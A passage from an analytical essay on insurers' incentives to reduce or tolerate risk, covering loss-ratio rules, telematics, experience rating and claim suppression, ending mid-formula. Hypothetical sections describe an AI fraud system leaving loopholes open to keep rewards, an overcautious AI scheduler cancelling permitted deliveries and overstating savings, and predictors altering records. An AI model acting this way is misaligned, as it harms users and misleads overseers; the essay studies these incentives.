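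Customers did much better with a second insurer. Where insured and uninsured customers faced the same loss, its average size fell to €7.71, the premium fell to €4.99, and customers could expect to keep €15.36. Insurers made essentially no profit, but they didn't remove the loss, because that would have left them with no business. One participant described trying to lower the loss in return for a higher premium, so that everyone would be better off, but the customers took the lower loss and stopped buying insurance.

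In another version, insurers could lower repair costs only for their own customers, and anyone without insurance faced a loss of €20. The insurers cut those costs to almost nothing and charged an average premium of €3.54. Nearly all customers bought insurance, and the insurers made a good profit despite competing. As with the tracker, insurers had no reason to avoid reducing losses when uninsured people couldn't share the benefit.

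The experiment shows that people given this power will use it, but not how often real insurers have it. In the experiment, no regulator was watching, participants could make losses larger at no cost, and the 60% risk was far higher than that of most insured events.

Hinloopen and Soetevent's real example is Dutch windscreen repair, where one company had about half the market and a contract with every insurer. According to prices published in 2012, it charged €494 to replace the windscreen of a Toyota Auris, a job that typically cost about €250. The higher price may have reflected better work, or insurers may have valued the convenience of a national chain. Hinloopen and Soetevent acknowledge that nobody can observe what the repairs would have cost without the insurers' influence. The Dutch competition authority looked into an earlier version of the argument and found no violation.

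### An industry's interest in risk

Insurers that compete on price might still share an interest in keeping the world risky. The law professors Avraham and Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer losses this year, but that insurers as a group need risk to persist. If insurers could jointly set society's level of risk, they would set it somewhat above the level that is best for everyone else.

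Insurers that gain from more risk still wouldn't want it to rise without limit. A disaster that hits many customers together could bankrupt an insurer, and people may give up driving if it becomes too dangerous. Insurers also can't easily agree on how much risk they want, although Avraham and Porat point out that a 1945 law exempts much of American insurance from federal antitrust rules and that the industry lobbies collectively. Congress narrowed the exemption for health insurers in 2021. The formal theory of how such collusion might work is less settled. *David Gilo, Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still lists Gilo's paper with Avraham on the subject as a working paper.

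Driverless cars are a good test, because fewer crashes would reduce the need for car insurance. Soetevent and Zhou quote an American insurer that listed them in a financial filing as a threat to demand. Avraham and Porat report that groups funded by insurers opposed a 2018 petition by General Motors to put fully driverless cars on the road. One group objected that the cars would lack high-beam headlights, which Avraham and Porat say the cars' sensors made unnecessary. The group could have raised this objection to protect insurers' business or out of concern for safety.

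Avraham and Porat's other examples can also be read in more than one way. American car insurers went to the Supreme Court to fight for automatic seat belts and airbags, which is hard to explain if they wanted more injuries. Avraham and Porat reply that insurers pushed harder for airbags than for seat belts because airbags led to more predictable claims for written-off cars. They also suspect that kidnap insurers pay ransoms too readily, since every ransom encourages more kidnapping and more demand for insurance. But they cite Anja Shortland, whose extensive research on that market found that insurers work together to stop ransoms from rising too high.

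There is better support for the claim that insurers can have an incentive to raise risk than for the claim that they act on it. Schlesinger and Venezian gave the possibility little attention because they expected the public to resist and regulators to step in. Their reasoning is convincing for anything as visible as sabotage, but Soetevent and Zhou answer that insurers advertise the losses they prevent, while nobody notices when they choose not to fund a safety campaign. They also say that there is no direct evidence of insurers obstructing driverless cars, and that they aim to show that it is theoretically possible. Avraham and Porat decline to judge whether insurers raise risk on purpose.

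### A rule that rewarded higher claims

The evidence is better on what insurers do when higher costs allow them to earn more. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims and quality improvement in the individual and small-group markets, and 85% in the large-group market. The share spent this way is called the *medical loss ratio*. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. According to a Cato Institute research summary, some states had used such ratios since 1980, but mainly to approve premiums in advance, without checking afterwards what insurers had spent.

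The rule limits profit as a share of premiums but doesn't limit its amount. Suppose an insurer collects 100 in premiums and pays 70 in claims. It must refund 10, which leaves 20 for administration and profit. If claims rise to 80, it owes no refund and still has 20, so it has no reason to prevent the extra 10 in claims. It also saves money if it stops haggling with hospitals. With claims at 70, the insurer could instead comply by cutting premiums to 87.5, but with the same customers that would leave it only 17.5.

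*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment. With annual data for 2005 to 2013, it compared insurers whose average ratio before the rule was below the new minimum with insurers that already complied or were exempt. If the rule changed behaviour, the two groups should have started to diverge in 2011.

In the individual market, claims per customer at the low-ratio insurers rose about 7% more than expected from past trends and the other insurers' experience, and the gap had grown to about 11% by 2013. In the group market, the estimated rise was 2%, but this figure is imprecise. Premiums showed no lasting change. In one version of the analysis, the insurers furthest below the minimum cut premiums in 2011, but a year later the effect had shrunk by more than half.

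Other parts of the Act took effect at about the same time, including a requirement to let young adults stay on their parents' policies. Cicala and colleagues therefore checked whether sicker new customers could explain the rise in claims at the low-ratio insurers. Even if enrolment had risen by 20%, near the top of the range their data allowed, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to account for the rise. The results also held when they excluded non-profit insurers, which the penalties didn't yet cover.

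It is less clear whether patients gained. Higher claims could mean that insurers offered more generous cover, which patients might value, or that doctors and hospitals got higher prices for the same care. The data didn't include deductibles or other charges to patients, so Cicala and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They found some evidence that the affected insurers cut administrative spending, which would fit with them making less effort to control costs, but the comparison used only one year of earlier data.

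The study measures what insurers paid, and total medical spending may have risen by less than those payments if patients paid a smaller share themselves. It does not suggest that insurers made anyone ill. But it does show the danger of judging a payment rule by whether people comply with it. The federal agency responsible for the rule cited refunds and higher ratios as signs of success, but an insurer could raise its ratio by letting its costs grow. The rule resembles the percentage fee in the shop example, except that there is a limit to what customers will pay for a policy.

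### AI systems that depend on a continuing risk

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to stop fraudulent payments. If training rewards the system for keeping total fraud losses low, it gains by preventing losses, like an insurer that has already sold its policies. If training rewards it for the value of the fraud it blocks, it is more like the maintenance system rewarded for each repair. Closing the loophole behind most of the attempts would then help the bank but reduce the system's later rewards, because there would be less fraud to block.

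Whether the system then has a reason to leave the loophole open depends on how far ahead its reward extends. An insurer's owners care about next year's profit, so they care about next year's demand. A system scored on one payment at a time gains nothing from future fraud. Its developer might gain from it if banks pay for each blocked payment or cancel the service once fraud becomes rare. The conflict Avraham and Porat describe between short-term and long-term interests would then be a conflict between the system and its developer.

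The developer's interest could still shape the system without anyone intending it to. If the developer keeps retraining the versions that banks renew and discards the rest, it may favour versions that block plenty of fraud but seldom remove the cause. Rival insurers would need meetings or lobbyists to act on a shared interest in risk, but copies of one AI system could all leave the same loophole open because they had the same training. A bank that compared its fraud losses with those of other banks using the system would then see nothing unusual.

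## What insurers' interventions do to safety and behaviour

Insurers mostly influence their own customers, and few get the chance to change how much risk there is in the world. Their tools are fairly standard. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes insurers that set prices by risk, choose whom to cover, write conditions into contracts, handle claims, give safety advice, pay for research and lobby governments. The table shows how some of these tools can prevent losses.

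| Tool | Example | How it can lower losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Car insurers give a discount, often 20%, for a hidden transmitter that helps recover a stolen car | The owner gets back some of what the precaution saves |
| Inspection | A nuclear insurer visits power plants and adds a surcharge where its engineers find problems | The insurer can charge for carelessness it would otherwise miss |
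| Conditions of cover | Cyber insurers sometimes insist on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Customers have to take the precaution to get the policy |
| Coaching | Pollution insurers send engineers to landfill sites | Customers learn about precautions they had overlooked |
| Safety research | Car insurers pay for crash tests | Buyers can pick safer cars, so manufacturers have a reason to build them |
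| Lobbying | Property insurers press towns to enforce stricter building codes | The precaution reaches people who aren't customers |

Baker and Swedloff point out that people who want to avoid accidents might take more care with insurance than without it, because they learn from the discounts which precautions work. Insurers can also profit from precautions that even well-informed customers would neglect. The hidden transmitter deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too, so the owner who pays for one gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers many of the cars in a city gets much more of it.

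### Insurers as private regulators

In their Cato Institute article, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers do this well enough to take over some of the work of government. They say insurers have better information than public agencies and more reason to use it properly, because an insurer loses money when it sets the wrong premium, while an agency that misjudges a risk doesn't pay for the accidents that follow. Competition should also stop insurers from demanding pointless precautions, since customers will accept a requirement only if it lowers their premium by more than it costs them.

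American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and rates how well they protect people. Insurers have published safety ratings for more than 50 years, and the ratings cover features, such as roof strength, that the government's rollover scores do not. Insurers jointly pay for a crash laboratory that no individual driver would fund, and uninsured drivers benefit as well.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews this debate and reports the objections of two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. One objection is that some of these tools only repair damage that insurance does. They regard a deductible as the absence of insurance, because the customer is bearing part of the loss again. If full cover led a shopkeeper to cut fire precautions from ten hours a month to four, and a deductible brought them back up to seven, the insurer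 could say that its contract had added three hours of care, but the shopkeeper would still be doing three hours less than with no insurance.

Another objection is that a liability insurer, which pays when someone successfully sues its customer, can save money without preventing any harm. Insurance against employees' lawsuits is probably the best example. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh, who found that these insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did much less to make workplaces healthier. (Employers whose premiums depend on past injury claims have a similar temptation to discourage workers from reporting injuries.)

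The two examples are easier to reconcile than the general arguments. A car insurer pays for injuries and wrecked cars, which stronger roofs can reduce, but an employment insurer pays for lawsuits, which careful paperwork may prevent more cheaply than better managers would. Even the evidence on car insurance isn't all favourable. Trout also cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance.

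### Weighing prevention against moral hazard

Trout's test compares the harm people suffer when a firm is insured with the harm they would suffer if it were uninsured. Insurance weakens the firm's reasons to be careful, but the insurer's efforts may strengthen them. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts have the larger effect, which Trout calls a *net regulatory effect*.

Suppose a small firm has assets of 20 and a 10% chance of a leak that would do 100 of damage to its neighbours. A better valve costs 3 and halves the chance of a leak. This prevents 5 in expected damage, so the valve is worth buying once the neighbours' losses are counted. But the firm can't lose more than the 20 it owns, so the valve saves the firm only about 1, and the firm doesn't buy it. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof* because it is too poor to pay what a court would order.

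Now suppose the law makes the firm insure against the full 100. As with the car lock, an insurer that can check for the valve charges 5 with it and 10 without it, so the firm buys the valve. If the insurer can't check, the firm still has no reason to buy it. The neighbours will receive compensation, but they are no safer. Insurance could even make them less safe. If the valve had cost 0.5, the uninsured firm would have bought it to protect its own assets, but full cover from an insurer that couldn't check would have removed that reason.

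The example also shows why Trout often favours compulsory insurance. Without insurance, the firm expects to lose 2 a year from leaks, so it won't choose to pay a premium of 5.

If a firm would be careful anyway, because it has plenty to lose or because its customers would notice carelessness, an insurer can add little and may do harm. Trout therefore expects the most benefit from insuring rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. He thinks insurers will try hardest to prevent accidents when they cover a few large firms for large sums, specialise in one industry, and are owned by their customers (*mutuals*). He also wants the law to assign responsibility clearly and strictly, so that preventing accidents works better than hiring a good lawyer.

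The studies of pollution insurance he cites fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have helped a little at best with small, frequent pollution, and sometimes to have made it worse. It appears to have reduced harm from large accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks.

In the United States, a specialist insurer of nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium after inspections. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident for every 400 years of operating a reactor. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one for every 20,000 years. A 1992 study of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

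Good estimates didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, whose operators already had liability cover. Trout accepts that it is hard to judge how many accidents there would have been without that cover. The industry afterwards set up its own safety institute and a mutual insurer, and he credits them with much of the later improvement in safety. But the government could also close plants and kept threatening tighter rules, so it is difficult to know how much of the improvement came from insurance. Trout relies mainly on economic theory and doesn't estimate the size of any effect, so his conditions are better as a guide to where insurance might help than as proof that it does.

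### AI developers and the experience of cyber insurance

Trout applies the test to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems and finds several reasons they might take too little care. They could cause more damage than they can pay for. They are racing one another for customers, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. He also thinks the founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident.

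He doesn't expect ordinary insurance to fix this. If the law required many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of cover each and allowed exclusions, insurers would probably exclude the catastrophic risks and wait for claims data on the rest. He would instead require only the few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for $2 billion or more each, and bar them from using insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. He hopes they would then form a mutual, as the nuclear operators did, which would specialise in preventing these accidents.

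Events since then support his doubts about the ordinary market. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses it has excluded, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he describes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI as one of several start-ups helping insurers price and cover AI risk. He also discloses this in the longer article, where he says the company didn't fund the research. The company could still gain from a law that made AI developers buy insurance. The step in his argument that most needs checking is that an insurer could tell a careful developer from a careless one, as the insurer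 in the valve example could.

Cyber insurers have mostly failed to encourage better security, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). In 2012, the American government brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would use their claims data to find out which security measures worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but the discounts largely didn't appear. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends more on security can expect to pay about the same premium as before.

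Schwarcz and Wolff think the main obstacle is the difficulty of finding out how secure a company is. Testing a large network takes time and expertise, so insurers send a questionnaire instead. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if the encryption is poorly done, or that it uses multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts don't have it. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Insurers may even avoid collecting details of an attack because they fear that people suing their customer will obtain those details.

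Trout replies that insurers have tools besides price. They can refuse to cover a company that doesn't take a basic precaution, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. He adds that a crude premium can discourage a company from taking on too much risky business, even if it doesn't make each piece of business safer.

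He also points out that cyber insurance has usually been profitable. In 2017, insurers paid out about 32% of premiums in claims and related costs, even though the NotPetya attack cost them around $3 billion. Schwarcz and Wolff put more weight on the surge in ransomware a few years later, which caught insurers by surprise, while Trout attributes the resulting losses largely to the pandemic. But profits are weak evidence about security, because an insurer can predict its total claims quite well from customers' revenue and industry while having no effect on their defences. Insurers may even add to the danger. Avraham and Porat argue that insured ransom payments help hackers fund further attacks.

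Schwarcz and Wolff seem to have the stronger argument on cyber insurance. One widely adopted precaution is an achievement, but much less than the government hoped for in 2012. Comparing break-ins at similar companies with and without insurance would be more convincing than anything either side offers about prices.

For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm occurs. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they discuss S.B. 53, a California law of the same year that requires large AI companies to report their technology's risks and their safeguards. Insurers could use these reports too, so regulation and insurance don't have to compete.

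### What drivers did while an insurer was watching

Car insurers can now observe their customers more cheaply by tracking their driving. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied the first major US programme that offered drivers a possible discount for accepting tracking. Their data came from one large insurer and covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

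New customers could plug a small device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and hard braking, and it beeped when the driver did something that would worsen their score. Volunteers got a discount averaging about 4.6% for signing up, and a good score reduced their later premiums. In most places only 10% to 20% of new customers finished the programme.

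Monitored drivers had fewer accidents than other drivers. The device may have changed how they drove, or careful drivers may have been more likely to volunteer because they had more to gain from showing an insurer how they drive. To tell these explanations apart, Jin and Vasserman followed the same drivers after the device was removed. If the volunteers had been safer drivers all along, their claims should have stayed low.

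Allowing for changes among drivers who were never monitored, drivers who volunteered for monitoring filed about 23% fewer claims in the monitored period than afterwards. The monitoring device was in the car for only 142 days of that period on average. Adjusting for this, Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the whole period makes a driver about 30% safer.

Changed behaviour accounted for 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers during the first six months, and self-selection accounted for the rest. An insurer that attributed the whole difference to its device would have overestimated the device's effect on driving by more than half.

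Jin and Vasserman have no claims data from before people joined the insurer, so they can't show directly that the two groups had been following similar trends. They checked the later periods, when nobody had a device, and found no sign that the groups diverged. They warn that volunteers may be unusually able to change how they drive, in which case the effect on an average driver would be smaller. They also can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone is watching.

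The improvement lasted about as long as the monitoring did. Drivers seem to have taken more care while their driving could affect their future premiums, then relaxed. The scores remained useful to the insurer for identifying risky drivers. In the following six months, the best-scoring fifth of volunteers filed about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth filed about 40% more.

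Jin and Vasserman also estimate, from the choices people made, that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid monitoring, perhaps because of lost privacy or the effort of driving more carefully. Despite this burden, which doesn't appear in the claims, they find an overall gain. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) puts it at about $13 per driver per year, counting customers, the insurer and its rivals. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from safer driving.

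The result might have been different if the device had been compulsory. The average driver's liability claims cost $164 every six months, so a 30% cut would save about $49, well below the $93. If every kind of claim fell by 30%, the saving would be about $97, roughly equal to the $93. This rough calculation leaves out harm that insurance doesn't pay for, but it suggests that the programme worked partly because people who hated the idea could refuse.

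### Lower losses at the customer's expense

An insurer that forced the device on everyone would see its claims fall and might never notice the $93. In 1991, Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom explained why this can happen when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose an insurer employs an engineer who is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She visits a factory to prevent fires and to make sure that the precautions don't disrupt production. Because her salary is fixed, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she spends 20 hours on each task, as the insurer asks. The insurer then adds a bonus for reducing fires. Every hour she spends on production now reduces her bonus, so she moves all 40 hours to fire prevention.

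If the factory needs both kinds of work, the bonus leaves it worse off. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract in such cases can be a flat salary, even when the employer could measure one of the tasks perfectly. An insurer that covers the whole loss has, in effect, a very large bonus for preventing losses and none for avoiding disruption.

Insurers can prevent losses by getting customers to do less, which can leave those customers worse off. Trout distinguishes the *level of care*, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from the *level of activity*, such as how many miles they drive. Both affect claims. The tracking device penalised mileage and night driving as well as speeding, and Jin and Vasserman counted claims per six months, not per mile. Some of the 30% improvement may therefore have come from people driving less, which was a loss to them if the journeys they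 gave up mattered.

Suppose a wholesaler delivers at night, when the roads are clear. The night runs are worth 10 a year to it after wages and fuel, and they add 6 a year to the claims its insurer expects to pay. Banning them would save 6 and cost 10, leaving the two companies 4 worse off in total. But the insurer's accounts include only the 6 saved on claims. If the premium is fixed and the wholesaler can't leave, the insurer gains by imposing the ban, and can truthfully report that accidents have fallen.

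If the wholesaler can move to a rival that charges the same premium and allows night deliveries, the insurer has to offer a discount of at least 10 to keep it. The ban on night deliveries saves the insurer only 6, so the insurer drops it. If the wholesaler couldn't leave, the insurer would have ignored the ban's cost to the wholesaler.

Leaving is rarely free. If switching costs the wholesaler s in paperwork and lost time, the insurer can keep it with a discount of only 10 − s. For values of s up to 10, the insurer's gain from the ban is

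6 − (10 − s) = s − 4.

The ban is therefore profitable whenever switching costs the customer more than 4. In car insurance, the obstacles to switching seem considerable. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver gives up $284 a year by not taking a better offer from another company.

The insurer can do better by allowing night deliveries for an extra 6. The wholesaler pays, because the deliveries are worth 10 to it, while a bakery that values its own at only 5 stops making them. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as an advantage insurers have over most government regulation. An insurer can price a risk and let each customer decide, without having to know what the deliveries are worth.

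But customers' freedom to leave an insurer protects only the customers. Suppose the night runs also do 5 of harm to the neighbours, which nobody has to pay for. A ban would now prevent a total harm of 11 at a cost of 10, but the wholesaler would still leave any insurer that imposed it. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a similar problem in which car insurance that pays only for the policyholder's own injuries encourages people to buy heavy cars, which protect those inside but do more damage to everyone else. Liability insurance helps to correct this by making the driver's insurer pay for other people's injuries too.

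### Predicting danger instead of restricting activity

People often impose blanket bans because they cannot predict when the danger will come. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) models a choice between following a fixed rule and deciding case by case with the help of a prediction. Its "protection" and "insurance" correspond to Ehrlich and Becker's self-protection and self-insurance, so "insurance" includes practical ways to limit damage, such as training a fire brigade. When predictions are good enough, people need less protection and insurance and can abandon the rule.

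Suppose the wholesaler delivers on 300 nights a year, each worth the same to it, and the 60 icy nights account for 5 of the 6 in expected claims. Cancelling only the icy nights would cost the wholesaler 2 and prevent 5 in losses, so the two parties would be 3 better off overall, compared with 4 worse off under the full ban. They would still gain from a forecast that caught 80% of icy nights and gave a false alarm on 10% of the others, which would prevent 4.1 in losses at a cost of 2.4.

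Agrawal and colleagues find that fixed rules remain attractive when a wrong decision would be especially costly. If accidents on icy nights were ten times as expensive, the same forecast would produce a net gain of 37.7, but the full ban would produce 41. The icy nights that the forecast misses would cost more than all the unnecessary cancellations under the ban.

Agrawal and colleagues also warn that case-by-case decisions can cause trouble elsewhere in an organisation. If a warehouse learns only each afternoon whether the lorries will run that night, it can't plan ahead as it could for regular night deliveries, and may need spare staff or extra stock. Better prediction can then increase the need for measures that limit losses from surprises. Agrawal and colleagues call such measures insurance, and so conclude that AI and insurance sometimes go together.

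A better forecast alone doesn't give the insurer a reason to use it for the customer's benefit. If the customer can't leave and the premium is fixed, the insurer still saves 6 from the full ban and only 4.1 from the selective one, so it will prefer the full ban unless it has to compensate the wholesaler for the lost deliveries.

### When an AI system's users can leave

An AI system that schedules the wholesaler's lorries could behave the same way if its developer trained it to minimise accidents. It might cancel deliveries whenever there was the slightest doubt about safety, and its safety record would look excellent. Whether the wholesaler could do anything about this depends partly on how it came to use the system.

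A business that chose the software, pays for it monthly and can see which deliveries it cancelled is well placed to leave if it is too cautious. Switching costs more once the system holds years of the business's records and settings, and it achieves little if rival systems have similar training and are just as cautious. The lorry drivers who lose their night shifts and the person waiting for a parcel have no contract to cancel.

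Even a user who leaves puts direct pressure only on the developer, not on the system. An insurer that loses a customer loses the premium, which is part of what it is trying to maximise. A system trained only on accidents isn't penalised for losing a customer, so the developer has to notice that customers are leaving, work out that excessive caution is the reason and change the training or the instructions. The developer is more likely to understand the problem if a wholesaler complains than if it cancels without explanation.

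The developer could also copy the insurer's surcharge by having the system tell the wholesaler how much cancelling tonight's run should save in losses, then letting the wholesaler decide. This depends on an honest estimate. An insurer in a competitive market that asked for 12 to cover a risk that costs 6 would lose the business to a rival. An AI system rewarded for fewer accidents would not be penalised for overstating the saving as 12, which would persuade a wholesaler that values its night deliveries at 10 to give them up.

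## Changing the record instead of the risk

The overcautious scheduling system at least prevents accidents. But a developer can usually train a system only on recorded accidents. A *record* is the trace an outcome leaves, such as a claim, a diagnosis code or a line in a log. A predictor rewarded according to records can increase its reward by reducing the actual loss, taking on easier cases or altering the record.

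### Three ways to improve a measured result

Suppose each recorded injury adds 3,000 to a warehouse firm's insurance premiums. The firm can buy lifting equipment, at a cost of 2,500 per injury prevented. It can hand the heaviest work to a contractor, at a cost of 1,500 for each injury that then goes on the contractor's record. Or it can persuade an injured worker to take paid leave instead of filing a claim, which costs 800 plus the risk of a 20,000 fine.

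If a is the chance of getting caught, hiding a claim costs 800 + 20,000a on average. When a is 2%, this is 1,200, so the firm hides claims. If inspectors raise a to 5%, hiding a claim costs 1,800 and the firm switches to the contractor, whose workers do the same dangerous lifting. The equipment becomes the cheapest option only if injuries to the contractor's workers also count towards the firm's premium and a is above 8.5%. Better auditing alone would change how the firm keeps injuries off its record without making anyone safer.

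The table gives the conditions that favour each method and the evidence that would help to identify it.

| Method | When it is likely to be cheapest | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the loss | A cheap precaution exists | Severe losses fall along with minor ones, and outside sources such as hospitals also see fewer |
| Select easier cases | The predictor can influence whom it serves, and the payment rule ignores some differences in risk | Results don't change for the people who stay, and the total across all providers is the same |
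| Alter the record | The predictor supplies the record and few people check it | Minor losses fall more than severe ones, and outside sources see no change |

These signs can appear even when nobody has hidden anything. If a firm buys better gloves, its workers will have fewer cuts but just as many broken backs, which looks as if the firm is concealing minor injuries.

### Employers rated on their own claims

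*Experience rating* means setting a customer's premium partly by that customer's own past claims. It is common in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, where it is meant to give employers a reason to prevent injuries. But an employer can lower its premium either by preventing injuries or by discouraging workers from filing claims. It therefore has the same temptation as a predictor that can change outcomes, although it doesn't forecast anything.

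In California, an employer above a certain size gets a rating that compares its past claims with those expected of similar employers in its industry. A rating above 100% usually raises its premium, and one below 100% usually lowers it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on worker safety in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, a study for the state's rating bureau, whose members are insurers.

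Injuries had long been declining because of automation and better safety practices. To avoid attributing that decline to the rating, researchers compared employers receiving their first rating with unrated employers of similar size in the same industries.

They also had to allow for luck. A rating is based on three years of claims, ending a year before it takes effect. An employer with an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whatever its rating, so they used the year in between as the starting point.

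In the first year of rating, claims per dollar of payroll fell by 17% at newly rated employers relative to the unrated group, and the effect lasted for the three years studied. Employers whose rating rose from below 100% to above it also improved relative to other rated employers. The difference reached 8% by the third year, and 15% in construction. The study didn't test what happens when a rating improves, so it doesn't rule out that some employers relax once their premiums fall.

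Its larger limitation is that it counted claims rather than injuries. If a worker hurt their back and the employer talked them out of filing, the data would look the same as if the injury had never happened.

### How much of the fall could be concealment

Employers can have a strong financial reason to hide a claim. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012), a set of conference slides, some marked as preliminary, gives the example of a small employer just large enough to be rated. A single claim of $3,700 raises its premiums by $12,000 over three years. If the employer paid the $3,700 itself without reporting the claim, it would save $8,300, less any penalty if it were caught.

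Some employers discourage claims. The Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims* summarises two Canadian investigations by the consultancy Prism Economics and Analysis. Prism read 100 randomly chosen files from Ontario cases in which the authorities had charged an employer. It found signs in 48 of them that the employer had tried to stop a worker from claiming, including nine overt threats. Because these employers had all been charged, we can't infer from this figure how common the practice is.

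Prism's work in Manitoba is more informative because it included a 2013 telephone survey of 200 injured workers. Among those who had lost time at work but hadn't applied for lost earnings, up to 6% had experienced overt suppression, such as pressure or false information about eligibility. The figure was up to 7.7% among those who hadn't applied for medical expenses.

Employers often used gentler methods. About 71% of the workers who had lost time said their employer kept paying them in some form. This might be generous, but it also removes much of the reason to claim. Prism also reviewed 1,329 accepted claims that supposedly involved no lost time, and judged that 11.4% probably did involve time off. In those cases, the employer may have made the injury look less serious instead of hiding it completely.

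These figures allow a rough check on the Californian result. The institute reports a general view that Canadian workers never claim for about 20% of the injuries that probably qualify. If California started at the same level, concealment could explain the whole 17% fall only if it raised the unclaimed share to about 34%. That would mean hiding another 14 injuries in every 100, nearly double the 7 or 8 that employers fail to report for any reason, according to Canadian surveys. The surveys may undercount, and California may differ from Canada. Even so, concealment seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, though it could easily explain a substantial part.

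Neuhauser and colleagues tried to distinguish hidden claims from prevented ones by looking at the average cost of a claim. Small claims are easier to hide, so hiding claims should raise the average. Suppose an employer has 80 claims of $1,000 and 20 of $20,000, an average of $4,800. Hiding ten of the small claims raises the average to about $5,220, while preventing a tenth of each kind leaves it unchanged.

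They estimated that by the third year of rating, newly rated employers had roughly 8% to 11% fewer claims than they would otherwise have had, with no change in the average cost per claim. They concluded that safety had improved, not that reporting had changed. This is decent evidence against the simplest form of concealment, but weaker evidence against the kind Prism found in Manitoba, because recording serious injuries as minor ones lowers the average cost and could offset the increase from hiding small claims.

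### What happened to severe injuries

An employer can't easily hide a death or a permanent disability, so these should show whether work has really become safer. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, studied 4,293 firms in British Columbia from 1983 to 1992. The province introduced experience rating for these firms in 1986 and 1987, and the rating could raise or lower a firm's premium by up to a third.

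| Type of claim | Average yearly claims per 1,000 workers | Estimated change after rating began |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | 60.5 | −8.3% |
| Short-term disability | 64.4 | −8.5% |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | +33.3% |
| Death | 0.05 | No statistically significant change |

Minor claims fell, while claims for permanent disability rose by a third. We wouldn't expect this pattern if workplaces had become safer in general. Deaths would have been the best test, but there was only about one a year for every 18,000 workers, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large fall or a large rise.

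One explanation is that the rating counted only costs paid within a window of about 30 months. The compensation board had assessed less than half of long-term disability costs by three years after the injury, so employers paid much less for a permanent injury than it cost and could gain by delaying the decision. Campolieti and colleagues suggest that employers hid minor injuries and disputed more serious claims.

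The cost figures fit the first part of that explanation. The average cost of a medical-only claim rose by $41, a large increase relative to the overall average of $83. Employers might have been hiding the cheapest claims, or recording some disabling injuries as medical-only. The average costs of other types of claims did not clearly change.

The rise in permanent disability is harder to explain. Hiding a sprain leads to a long-term disability claim only if the worker keeps lifting and gets worse, which these data can't show. More than 90% of the firms entered the scheme in the same year, so there was almost no unrated group for comparison. If the board had become more generous with disability pensions at about the same time, the results would look much the same.

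Still, the rise in long-term claims matters because they are so expensive. At the average costs in the study, the drop in minor claims would have saved about $10,400 per 1,000 workers each year, while the extra long-term claims would have cost about $13,000. An official who counted claims would have seen an 8% improvement, even though total costs may have gone up.

The design of the scheme also seems to matter. The Institute for Work & Health followed 13,000 organisations in Ontario and 6,600 in British Columbia for five years. *Experience rating*, a collection of the institute's research summaries, reports that claims fell further in Ontario but the decline lasted longer in British Columbia.

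Experience rating probably does prevent some injuries, and the Californian study is the best designed of these studies for testing that. None of them can show how much of the fall in claims came from prevention and how much from concealment. Comparing hospital admissions for work injuries before and after an employer's first rating would give much better evidence, because the employer doesn't write the hospital's records. Newfoundland and Labrador already pays for prompt medical reports of workplace injuries. These often arrive before the worker's own claim, which gives the employer less opportunity to suppress it.

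### Insurers paid for sicker patients

Like employers, American health insurers can gain by changing the record, in their case by making their customers look sicker. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lets its members choose a private plan instead, under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. About 35 million people had done so by 2025. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a *risk score* that predicts the cost of that person's care from their age, sex, diagnoses and other characteristics.

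For one member, the insurer keeps roughly

Bs − c,

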